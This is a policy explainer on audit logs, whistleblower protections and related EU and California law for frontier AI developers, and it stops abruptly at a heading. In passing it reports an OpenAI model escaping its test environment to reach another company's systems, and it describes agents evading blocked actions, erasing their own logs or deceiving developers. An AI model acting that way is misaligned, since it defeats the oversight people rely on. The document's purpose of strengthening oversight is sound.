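# Tamper-evident audit logs and whistleblower protections for AI developers

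## What records and insiders each reveal

Audit logs and whistleblower protections help people outside an organisation find out what happened inside it. An audit log is a time-ordered record of who did or decided what, which an organisation keeps so that others can check it later. A whistleblower is someone who learns of a danger or wrongdoing through their work and reports it to somebody who might act on it, such as a superior, the board, a regulator or sometimes the press. Aviation, finance and nuclear power have used both logs and whistleblower protections for decades. Since about 2020 researchers, and later employees, have called for them at companies that develop advanced AI.

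The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the largest models. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models. They know least about systems that a company uses only internally. Some developers are far more open than others, and the survey notes that secrecy sometimes protects legitimate trade secrets.

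### How a developer makes and releases a model

Developers and data workers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet. They remove duplicates and may also remove private details or dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the main training run, the developer feeds this data to the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The run gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run, and each test result describes one particular checkpoint.

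In post-training, the developer refines the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer typically alternates between this training and tests until the model meets its specifications. Some tests measure usefulness, while dangerous-capability tests check whether the model could give real help to someone planning an attack, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. Because training and testing alternate, a model can change after the test that was supposed to clear it.

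Engineers next combine the model with other components. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface and web access. A product may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests. The model alone and the finished product can therefore get quite different results on the same test.

Someone then decides to deploy the system. A company can give it to its own staff before offering it to customers, or never offer it to customers at all, and the system can cause harm before any public release. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. After release, the developer keeps updating the system and has to decide with each update whether to test it again.

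Knowledge of all this is scattered. The data team knows what it filtered out, the training engineers know which settings produced which checkpoint, and the testers know how hard they tested the model. Whoever approves the launch probably works from a summary, and directors may know even less. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former board member Shivon Zilis said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but it is plausible that a board would learn of a launch late.

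Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write that people who are not employees do much of the serious testing. These testers can see more than the public can, but the company controls their access and can revoke it. Other outsiders have only the product and the documents the company publishes about it.

### Logs, whistleblowers and the word "immutable"

Definitions of an audit log differ in which events they cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, such as who accessed a system and what operations they performed. It defines an *audit trail* more strictly, as a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events that led to a result. Neither definition clearly covers a manager's decision to launch a product. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian,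 2026) explicitly includes such decisions. It proposes recording approvals and waivers, with the names of those who gave them, alongside datasets and training runs. This broader definition is more useful for AI developers because the event most worth checking is often a decision.

Engineers build these logs to be tamper-evident, write-once, or both. People often call them immutable, but that word is too strong if taken literally, because whoever runs the computers can usually find a way to alter or replace what is stored on them.

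A tamper-evident log lets a later check detect whether someone has changed or deleted an entry. The check generally relies on hashes, short fingerprints of data that change if any bit of the data changes. Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing data before a set date. If an administrator tries to turn a failed test into a pass, write-once storage blocks the edit, though the administrator might wait for the date to pass or swap in a different disk. With a tamper-evident log, an administrator with enough access can make the edit, but the next competent check will expose it. Ojewale and colleagues list "immutability" among the properties of a good log and then explain it as "tamper evident or read only", which is typical of how loosely people use the word. None of these properties shows whether an entry was true when someone wrote it.

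A whistleblower may report to a manager or a regulator as well as leak to the press. Whether the law protects the whistleblower is a separate matter. In legal terms, a protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making, and retaliation is harm the employer inflicts because of a protected disclosure.

### Did the company run the test, and did it heed the result?

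In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised to test before any release whether the model gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. The developer releases a model in June. Outsiders want to know whether the company ran the test and heeded the result.

Suppose the company kept a good log. An entry for 2 May shows that the testing team ran the test on a named checkpoint and recorded a score just under the threshold. An entry for 20 May shows that a named vice-president approved the launch. From these entries an investigator learns that a test result existed before the approval, and who signed. The log should also show whether the company launched a later checkpoint than the one it tested. Such a log would improve on many current deployments, where, according to Ojewale and colleagues, the same facts are scattered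 across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, so that an organisation struggles to assemble a coherent timeline even for its own review.

It is harder to establish whether anyone heeded the result. A log shows the order of events, as Ojewale and colleagues concede, but not whether one caused another. The two entries would look the same whether a vice-president studied the result for a week or never opened it. A written rationale would help somewhat, though people can write one afterwards or copy it from the last launch.

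The score is informative only if the test could have caught a dangerous model. The testers might have given the model one attempt at each question, when a determined attacker would make a hundred. Or they might have tested a version that refused to answer, and recorded the refusals as a lack of ability. The entry for 2 May would look the same in either case. The log also can't contain what nobody entered. If the team ran the test in April, got a score above the threshold, changed the questions and ran it again, a log with only the May run would be intact but badly misleading.

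A member of the testing team could supply most of what is missing. She can say that the questions were too easy, that colleagues objected at the time, and that her manager told her to keep an April run out of the system. An outsider would probably have no other way to learn this.

Her account is incomplete in other ways. She saw only one team's work, so she may not know that a second group repeated the test properly in mid-May, or that the vice-president asked for an extra filter and got it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that employees can identify unsafe practices only if they are well informed about the scope of what their organisation is developing. She may also misremember dates, and the company can answer that she misunderstood the test or bears a grudge. If she has no other evidence, an outsider has to decide whom to believe. She may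 also reasonably decide to say nothing.

Used together, audit logs and insiders make up for some of each other's faults. Once an insider mentions an April run, an investigator knows to look for it in the log, and a missing entry that might have gone unnoticed becomes a finding. The log's dated entries also let the investigator check the insider's memory.

Something close to the invented case came up at the OpenAI trial. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified about a conversation with its chief executive, Sam Altman. She said Altman once told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. A reliable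 log of legal clearances could have quickly shown whether the lawyers had given that clearance, but it would not have recorded what Altman told Murati. Her testimony did, but it is one participant's account, and the public heard it only after she had left the company and lawyers had questioned her under oath.

### Where the two proposals came from

Brundage and colleagues, a large group from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, published their report in April 2020, after a workshop the year before. They objected that many AI organisations had announced ethics principles, but nothing bound the organisations to comply and outsiders could not tell whether they did. The group wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders could weigh against evidence and argument.

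One of their ten recommendations was that standards bodies should work with academia and industry on requirements for audit trails, their term for audit logs, in safety-critical uses of AI. An audit trail could cover everything from the first definition of a system's purpose, through training, to the analysis of an accident. They noted that developers could already produce much of the raw material, including code changes, records of training runs and model outputs. But AI had no counterpart to IEC 61508, a safety standard that nuclear power and other industries use, to specify which of these records a developer must have. They called audit trails an immature mechanism for AI and warned that some important claims cannot be verified. A developer's claim that it heeded a test may well be one of them.

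The same report argued that employees need safe channels for raising concerns and that management must take those concerns seriously. It discussed this in one paragraph and made no separate recommendation about it.

A year later, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) tried to make the idea enforceable in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*. The group of twenty included a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. They proposed that independent auditors check a risk assessment made before a system goes into use, an audit trail of its operation, and its compliance with each jurisdiction's rules. The auditors would apply yes-or-no rules, much as financial auditors do, and insurers, courts or government agencies could require the audit.

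Falco and colleagues were considering self-driving cars, medical devices and trading systems, and they modeled their audit trail on the aircraft flight recorder. Such a log starts when the machine starts working. In the invented case, it would begin in June, after every decision that anyone wanted to examine. The risk assessment comes closer to covering those decisions, but a yes-or-no rule works much better for checking whether the company ran a test than whether the test was any good. Falco and colleagues also said that recorder data is not enough by itself. They described accident investigation as a human process in which investigators collect witness testimony and forensic evidence and interpret them alongside the recording.

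On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind made the case for insiders as witnesses in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower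 law did not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The tester in the invented case would face this difficulty, since a company that launches a model based on a bad test may not have broken any law.

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. (One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues.)
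- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

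The fourth principle goes furthest, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

The letter's principles were voluntary commitments, and it did not ask companies to change what they record. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, report that as of August 2026 Congress had several bills to protect AI whistleblowers before it but had not yet passed any.

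## What a developer's log would record

AI developers already keep many logs, mostly to find bugs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of logging from auditing. Programmers choose which events go into a debugging log, and nobody guarantees that it is complete or consistent. An audit record has a fixed structure, and the system has to produce one for every decision it covers. Tagging debugging messages "for compliance" does not turn them into an audit log in this sense. The developer has to decide in advance which events and fields to record, based on what somebody might later need to know.

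### Fields that every entry needs

Ojewale and colleagues propose a short list of fields for every event. Each entry has its own identifier, the time, the system that wrote it, the person or program that acted, and the type of event. It also has identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a free-form field for details. Two fields hold hashes that link the entry to the one before it, and an optional field holds a signature.

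Identifiers link the log's entries, so an investigator can use one model's identifier to retrieve its datasets, test results and approvals in order, even though different teams recorded them in different tools. But the identifiers have to be exact. Ojewale and colleagues print a sample entry that registers a public collection of film reviews, with "latest" as its version and "unknown" as its licence. "Latest" may refer to different files next year, so the entry does not establish what data a model learned from. A hash of the files would establish this, but the researchers' software does not require one, though it accepts one.

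*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on some fact and no relevant log entry has a field for it, nobody can decide from the log whether the company kept the rule. The paper treats "undecidable" as a third verdict beside "comply" and "violate". Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release. An auditor needs the hash of the tested weights, the hash of the released weights and the time of both events. Without the second hash, the auditor can't check the promise, whatever else the log contains. A developer can avoid this by listing the facts the log must record to settle each of its promises.

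### From training data to release

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence that a company's own auditors would want at each phase of a model's life, with a check to perform on each item. Most of the catalogue below comes from that list and from the event types of Ojewale and colleagues.

| Event | Fields beyond the common ones | Question it later answers |
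|---|---|---|
| Dataset added or filtered | Source, licence, hash of the files, filter version, amount removed | Did the model learn from material that the company said it had removed? |
| Training run started, changed or stopped | Code version, settings, dataset hashes, chips and hours, total operations, reason for stopping | How did the company make the model, and did it cross a legal computing threshold? |
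| Checkpoint saved or converted | Hash of the weights, run and step, hash of the checkpoint it came from | Is the released model the one that the testers tested? |
| Safety test started, finished or abandoned | Checkpoint hash, test version, safeguards on or off, attempts per question, result | Did the test happen, and could it have caught a dangerous model? |
| Threshold or safety plan changed | Old and new wording, reason, approver | Did the company move the threshold after seeing a score? |
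| Release approved, refused or widened | Evidence, reasons, dissent, conditions | Who decided, on what grounds and over whose objection? |
| Weights read or copied | Person or program, checkpoint hash, purpose, destination | Who could have leaked or misused the model? |
| Safeguard switched off or loosened | Which safeguard, for which users, start and end, reason, approver | Was the protection that the company described in force at the time? |
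| Internal use begun or expanded | Teams, purpose, permissions, tests completed | What could the model do inside the company before release? |
| Action by an AI agent | Instruction, permission, tool, inputs and outputs, blocked attempts | What did the agent do, and who had set it going? |
| Incident opened or closed | Time noticed, evidence consulted, decision, follow-up | When did the company know, and what did it do? |

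Some of these entries are harder to get right than they look. For example, a developer might claim to have filtered instructions for growing pathogens out of its training data. The amount removed shows only that a filter ran. To learn what the filter missed, an auditor needs its exact version to run it again on documents known to be harmful.

A training run needs several entries because engineers stop runs when chips fail or the model's error suddenly jumps, and they may resume with different settings or data. An entry from the first day alone would describe only the plan. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), in which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviews public comments on AI accountability, cites a proposal to keep everything necessary to retrain the model, including the random seed. Nobody is likely to repeat a frontier training run for an audit,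 so auditors would mostly use these records to check the company's account of how it made the model.

For checkpoints, Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors compare the hash of the weights that went through safety testing with the hash of the weights in production. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, because engineers often compress a model so that it takes less computing power to run, and this changes the hash completely. The log therefore needs to record the hash before and after each conversion. The company also has to keep the weights themselves, because a hash only identifies a checkpoint and auditors would need the weights to rerun a test.

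Safety test runs can go unreported. Nian and colleagues point out that a software agent's record may not show whether a phase never happened or happened without leaving an entry, and they suggest marking the beginning and end of each phase. The same markers would suit safety tests. If the testing software writes an entry when each test starts, a run that the team abandons because it is going badly will leave a start entry with no matching end entry.

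Changes to thresholds need their own entries because companies' public accounts of them are incomplete. Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous, how they will test for them and how they will respond to the results. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks with what each developer published about the revision. It counted 392 material changes to commitments across eight revisions that had such an account. For 64 per cent of these changes, the account did not identify both the specific commitment that had changed and the direction of the change. The figure is 30 per cent on a more lenient count, which requires the account to indicate only the kind of commitment affected.

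In one case, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as its example of a substantial acceleration. The revised version dropped the number and dates and referred only to "historical rates", yet the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Across twelve revisions, including four that xAI published without any account of the changes, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, the other coders were all language models, and the 64 per cent falls to 49 when the unit is a section instead of a single commitment. Even the lower figures are a good reason to log each changed commitment separately, with the old and new wording side by side. Developers also replaced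 nine files without changing the version label, twice with material changes, so other log entries should cite the framework by its hash as well as its version number. An internal log could also record whether the threshold moved before or after a model exceeded it, which no published document reveals.

### Access, internal use and agents

After a model is approved, an investigator needs more than the hash of its weights, because the same weights can run with a filter on or off, or with different standing instructions. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the log to record every change to the running configuration, and who has the power to change it or roll it back. If a developer switches off its biology filter for one large customer, the product's public description stays the same and only the configuration entry shows the change.

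Internal use of a model should be logged in the same way as a release. Outside checks largely miss the period of internal use, as Gomez and colleagues note, even though staff could misuse the model, thieves could steal it, or it could act harmfully on its own. A developer that logs only public launches would have no record of who decided to let an untested model write code on the company's own systems.

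AI agents, systems that act by running code, sending messages or calling other software, need the most detailed entries. Nian and colleagues observe that the event list of Ojewale and colleagues covers the life of a model but omits agents' actions, such as tool calls, retries and tasks that one agent delegates to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording the inputs, the tools called and their parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. It also recommends recording the agent's written reasoning, including plans it rejected, though this text may not reflect what produced the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the human instruction behind the action and the chain of delegation at that moment. Links showing how one step depended on another take the most resources to record and search.

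An agent's log has two unusual weaknesses. The agent may have enough access to erase it, so the developer has to keep the log where the agent cannot write freely. A full log also gathers personal data, access credentials and task details in one place, which makes it attractive to thieves. *Authorization Architectures* describes the conflict between completeness and privacy as intrinsic. Developers can shorten or black out sensitive fields, but an investigator may later need the information they removed.

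Speed is a smaller obstacle. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, software that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99 per cent of calls, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but only part of the chain of delegation that an investigator needs to find the person responsible.

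### Machine events and decision records

A developer's log would contain machine events, which software records automatically when it does something such as save a checkpoint or complete a deployment, and decision records, which people write. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish three types of decision record: approvals, waivers that permit a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope, and attestations, such as a statement that an evaluation was complete. Each record includes an owner, a rationale, the models or datasets it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

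Their Python library, a small open-source prototype, handles both kinds. An engineer adds a short piece of code to a training script, which then logs the start and end of fine-tuning, each evaluation and each saved checkpoint. Another component logs requests to the finished model, by default as hashes and response times rather than text. For decisions, a command-line tool prompts the user for an owner, a rationale and a scope, and writes the answers to the same file. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurement. The prototype covers adapting and serving existing models, so it gives little indication of the overhead of logging a pre-training run across tens of thousands of chips.

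Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the log's use with two invented scenarios. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The log's machine events would show which version of the model was live, with which instructions and settings, and its approvals would show who allowed the rollout and on what conditions. In the other, a hospital notices that patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up after doctors used an AI note-writer. The vendor holds the training records and the hospital holds the deployment records, so investigators can link them only if both use the same identifiers. Ojewale and colleagues accept that the bank would still have to interview staff and the hospital would still have to review patients' charts. Because the scenarios are invented, they show what a log could contain but are not evidence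 that logs improve investigations.

Decisions are harder to log than machine events because no system records them automatically. A vice-president may approve a launch by nodding in a meeting, or by letting a deadline for objections pass. Whoever writes the entry may also want to keep it vague, since a clear rationale is easier to hold against them if the launch goes badly.

Yet people who dispute responsibility rarely dispute the machine events. They may agree that the model launched on 3 June with a given score, but disagree about whether anyone with authority knew of the danger and accepted it, or had already promised to wait. The conversation that Murati described at the OpenAI trial concerned this kind of record, a clearance that the lawyers may or may not have given.

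As a partial remedy, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the rules for a high-risk system require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment. The developer can build this into its release software, so that a launch does not proceed until someone has signed. The log will then show who approved the launch and when, though the recorded rationale may still be worthless.

### A release decision written out in full

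Suppose that the company in the earlier hypothetical case had logged everything, including the April test. Its release entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | 2026-0520-0093; 20 May 2026, 16:42:08 UTC |
| System and event type | Release approval tool; approval with conditions |
| Decided by | M. Hargrove, vice-president for products |
| Model | Run 14, checkpoint 61,000; weights hash 9c41…e07b |
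| Datasets | Pre-training set 7 (hash 30ad…51c2); post-training set 22 (hash b86f…0d94) |
| Deployment | Public chat product, all users, from 3 June |
| Rule in force | Safety framework 2.3 (hash 5be0…a718): no release if the novice-help score exceeds 20 |
| Completed tests | 14 April, checkpoint 58,000, question set A: 24. 2 May, checkpoint 61,000, question set B: 19. 16 May, checkpoint 61,000 with biology filter, second team, question set B: 11 |
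| Abandoned tests | 29 April, checkpoint 61,000, question set B: server fault after 40 of 200 questions |
| Reasons | "The current checkpoint is under the limit and the filter lowers the score further. Set B replaced set A because reviewers found 18 questions ambiguous. I read all three reports and met the testers on 19 May." |
| Alternative rejected | Release to 500 vetted customers first: "The result of 16 May leaves enough margin." |
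| Dissent | T. Osei, biological testing: "Those 18 questions were among the hardest, and ten attempts per question is too few. We should run set A again first." |
| Reply to dissent | "A rerun takes three weeks. The filter covers the subjects of the 18 questions." |
| Conditions | Filter stays on for all users. Approval lapses if the weights or the filter change. Review on 3 September |
| Waivers | None |
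| Supporting files | Three test reports, minutes of 19 May, safety case version 4, each with its hash |
| Integrity fields | Hash of previous entry 77d2…19ab; hash of this entry c3f9…6e50; Hargrove's signature |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites recommendations to make safety cases a key input to deployment decisions. It also notes that different levels of risk may call for different kinds of release, such as gradual or restricted release. The entry therefore includes the alternative that Hargrove rejected.

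A reader of this entry would probably look first at the change of question set. The score fell from 24 to 19 between April and May, but both the checkpoint and the questions had changed, so nobody can tell whether the model had become safer or the test easier. Osei wanted to run set A on the May checkpoint, which would have separated the two explanations. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors search board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, and the two dissent fields would make that search much quicker. The entry also makes Hargrove answerable for claiming to have read the reports, though it doesn't prove that Hargrove read them.

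Such an entry might take a couple of hours to write. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that good audit trails may slow development, but Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of roughly one major release every 110 days, at which full release entries would add very little work.

### How much data a log would produce

The volume depends heavily on how finely the developer records training. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, go about as far as anyone could, with a system called FG-Trac that follows each training example individually. It keeps five logs:

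- a pseudonym for the person that the data came from
- the example's role, such as training or testing
- where a model combines several types of data, how much weight it gave each type
- a score for the example's contribution to the model's answers
- a general record of training actions, times and model versions

The contribution score uses gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most change the model's error on that example. For a training example *j* and an answer *i* that someone wants to explain, FG-Trac takes the two gradients at each chosen checkpoint *c*, multiplies them together as a dot product, and adds up the results:

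score(*j* → *i*) = Σ_c ∇loss(*i*, *c*) · ∇loss(*j*, *c*)

If the gradients point the same way, learning from *j* also helped with *i*, and the score is positive.

Chen and colleagues measured how much time and storage logging takes when training small models. For an image classifier that went through 60,000 images 100 times, logging raised the time per pass by less than 2 per cent, from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds. The log came to about 1.2 gigabytes, or 200 bytes per image per pass. Logging slowed a more complicated model more. Training took 2.5 times as long on brain scans from 871 people and 2.9 times as long on scans from 582 people.

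A frontier developer could sensibly record which documents went into training and when, but skip the contribution scores. If it trains once on ten billion documents, a log with 200 bytes per document takes up two terabytes, which is practical to store. Computing a gradient for one document takes about as much computation as training on it again, so scoring every document at ten checkpoints would require roughly ten times the computation of the original run. A log without scores would help someone who wants to know whether the company used their data, but it would show little about whether the company heeded a safety test. FG-Trac also assumes that the operator does not bypass the logging.

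For the log as a whole, the following round numbers are assumptions about a large developer and do not come from any company:

| Kind of entry | Entries per day | Size of each | Volume per day | Volume per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | 200 | 5 kilobytes | 1 megabyte | 365 megabytes |
| Training, testing, access and configuration events | 1 million | 1 kilobyte | 1 gigabyte | 365 gigabytes |
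| Internal agents' actions, with inputs and outputs | 5 million | 20 kilobytes | 100 gigabytes | 36.5 terabytes |
| Customer requests, without their text | 1 billion | 1 kilobyte | 1 terabyte | 365 terabytes |

The Alan Turing Institute's warning that such projects generate terabytes of logs and other stored material is therefore plausible, but nearly all the volume comes from agents and customers. Seven years of the million daily events from training, testing, access and configuration would take up about 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Seven years is a realistic retention period. NTIA agrees that developers should keep documentation throughout a system's development and use and for some years afterwards, and it quotes commenters who suggested either three years or at least seven.

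Developers will want to sample or summarise the two largest categories, and both methods lose rare events. If a developer keeps a random 1 per cent of entries, there is a 1 per cent chance of keeping the record of a single dangerous action. For an action that happened five times, the chance of keeping at least one record is about 5 per cent. If the developer samples each entry independently, the chance of keeping a whole chain of five linked actions is one in ten billion. Keeping every entry from 1 per cent of sessions would at least preserve some whole chains.

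Summaries lose the order and context of events. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A summary of only the final action shows an ordinary email, and a daily count of blocked attempts does not connect the block to the email that followed. An auditor with only these summaries can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or evaded a rule.

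A reasonable compromise is to keep all decision records and machine events from training, testing, access and configuration, along with every blocked or failed agent action, and to sample only routine traffic. The developer could keep full detail for a short period in case someone discovers a problem. The length of that period matters. Gomez and colleagues describe a fictional audit finding in which a company's standard deletion schedule had removed the key conversations before anyone investigated the incident.

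### Would staff stop writing things down?

People who expect outsiders to read their notes may write fewer and blander ones. A tester who would have typed "these questions are too easy" in a team chat might say it in the corridor instead, and a manager might ask for a phone call. The company's lawyers could well encourage this, since a written warning that the company overrode is useful to anyone who later sues. Bank staff did something similar when they moved business conversations to messaging apps that their employers did not record. Safety could suffer, because engineers rely on blunt notes to catch each other's mistakes.

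We can only guess how large this effect would be at AI developers. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to test whether the availability of an audit changes behaviour. They also warn against using logs as an excuse to surveil workers.

One reply is to log decisions but not conversations. The release entry above contains a few sentences of reasons and no emails or chat messages. Testers could still argue freely in their own channels and log only the objection they want on record. Investigators would lose the informal discussion, which is often more revealing, but they would also lose it if logging conversations pushed people to talk outside company systems.

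Access rules can also help, because staff may write more openly for a few known readers. A company can't promise them, however, that a court will never order disclosure. Gomez and colleagues propose that generalist auditors see policies and governance documents. Only technical evaluators would see the records of adversarial testing, in a secure environment that prevents them from exporting anything. Ojewale and colleagues want the company to log each inspection of the log.

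The log can also protect the people who write in it. If the model later helps someone cause harm, an employee who opposed its release can point to an objection logged beforehand, and the person who approved the release can show the reasons for it. But employees will record objections only if they trust the company not to punish them, so the quality of the decision records depends partly on how the company treats people who object.

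Finally, if the release software requires a signed approval, staff cannot easily keep a decision out of the log, though they can still withhold their doubts. Many would probably write "none" in the dissent field, so forty approvals in a row with no recorded objection would be poor evidence that nobody objected. The risk that staff will withhold doubts is a strong reason not to record everything they say to each other. It is a much weaker reason not to keep a short signed record of each release, waiver and change of threshold, because many companies now have only scattered emails or no record at all.

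## Records and audits the law already requires

The laws written for AI developers mostly require documents, such as a description of the model, a safety plan or a report after a serious incident. None requires a tamper-evident log or a signed release entry like the one in the invented example. The European Union goes furthest, because its code for developers also covers how a company decided to release a model.

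As of December 2026, frontier developers must comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models and with California's SB 53. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027, though Illinois' audit requirement doesn't start until 2028. EU logging rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, take effect in December 2027.

### In force: the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 53, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires the company to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The company must provide it on request to national authorities and the European AI Office, which supervises these models. Annex XI lists the contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the filtering methods and the amount of computation. It also requires the "key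 design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". If a model may pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the company must add its evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing.

This covers several of the events a good log would record, but only describes them. A company could write the whole document in the week before release. Updating it as required could even destroy evidence, if each new version replaced the last.

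The EU's Code of Practice, which describes how a developer can comply with the Act, addresses part of this problem. Companies that sign its Transparency chapter promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market, to control the documentation for "quality and integrity", and to keep it "protected from unintended alterations". No other AI law discussed here comes as close to requiring tamper evidence. But an investigator would worry most about intended alterations, and the chapter doesn't prescribe a method for detecting them.

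The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, which tests AI models and summarises these laws for laboratory staff. Meta did not sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report justifying why the systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment.

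In the invented case, the company would therefore have to tell the AI Office why it considered a score of 19 acceptable and how it decided to launch. But the duty to record that decision is weak, because Measure 10.1 lets signatories leave the information in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks. Scattered emails would be enough if the company could still find them. The Code also doesn't specifically require the company to include Osei's objection.

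Signatories must also report serious incidents. METR lists the deadlines: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. While the incident is unresolved, the company reports again at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause and the chain of events, and the company keeps the documentation for at least five years. A developer would struggle to reconstruct a chain of events without logs, so this duty probably encourages logging more than the general documentation rules do.

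Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

### In force: California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how outsiders were involved.

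The framework has to describe how the company reviews those assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model. SB 53 does not require a record of how the company made any particular decision, and it sets no retention period for test results or training records. Its only retention rule requires a company that redacts part of a published document to keep the missing text for five years. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make silent revisions of the kind that Zhu counted riskier, although the company makes the first judgement about which changes are material.

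Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) prints the clause in full. The word "any" leaves some doubt about what a company must send if it made no assessment that quarter. SB 53 gives no agency a standing right to read the records behind the summary.

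All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer may therefore not have to report a model that escapes from a test environment and hurts nobody, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The EU's Code is broader on this point because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if nobody is injured.

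A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every half hour. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

### Enacted, but not yet in force

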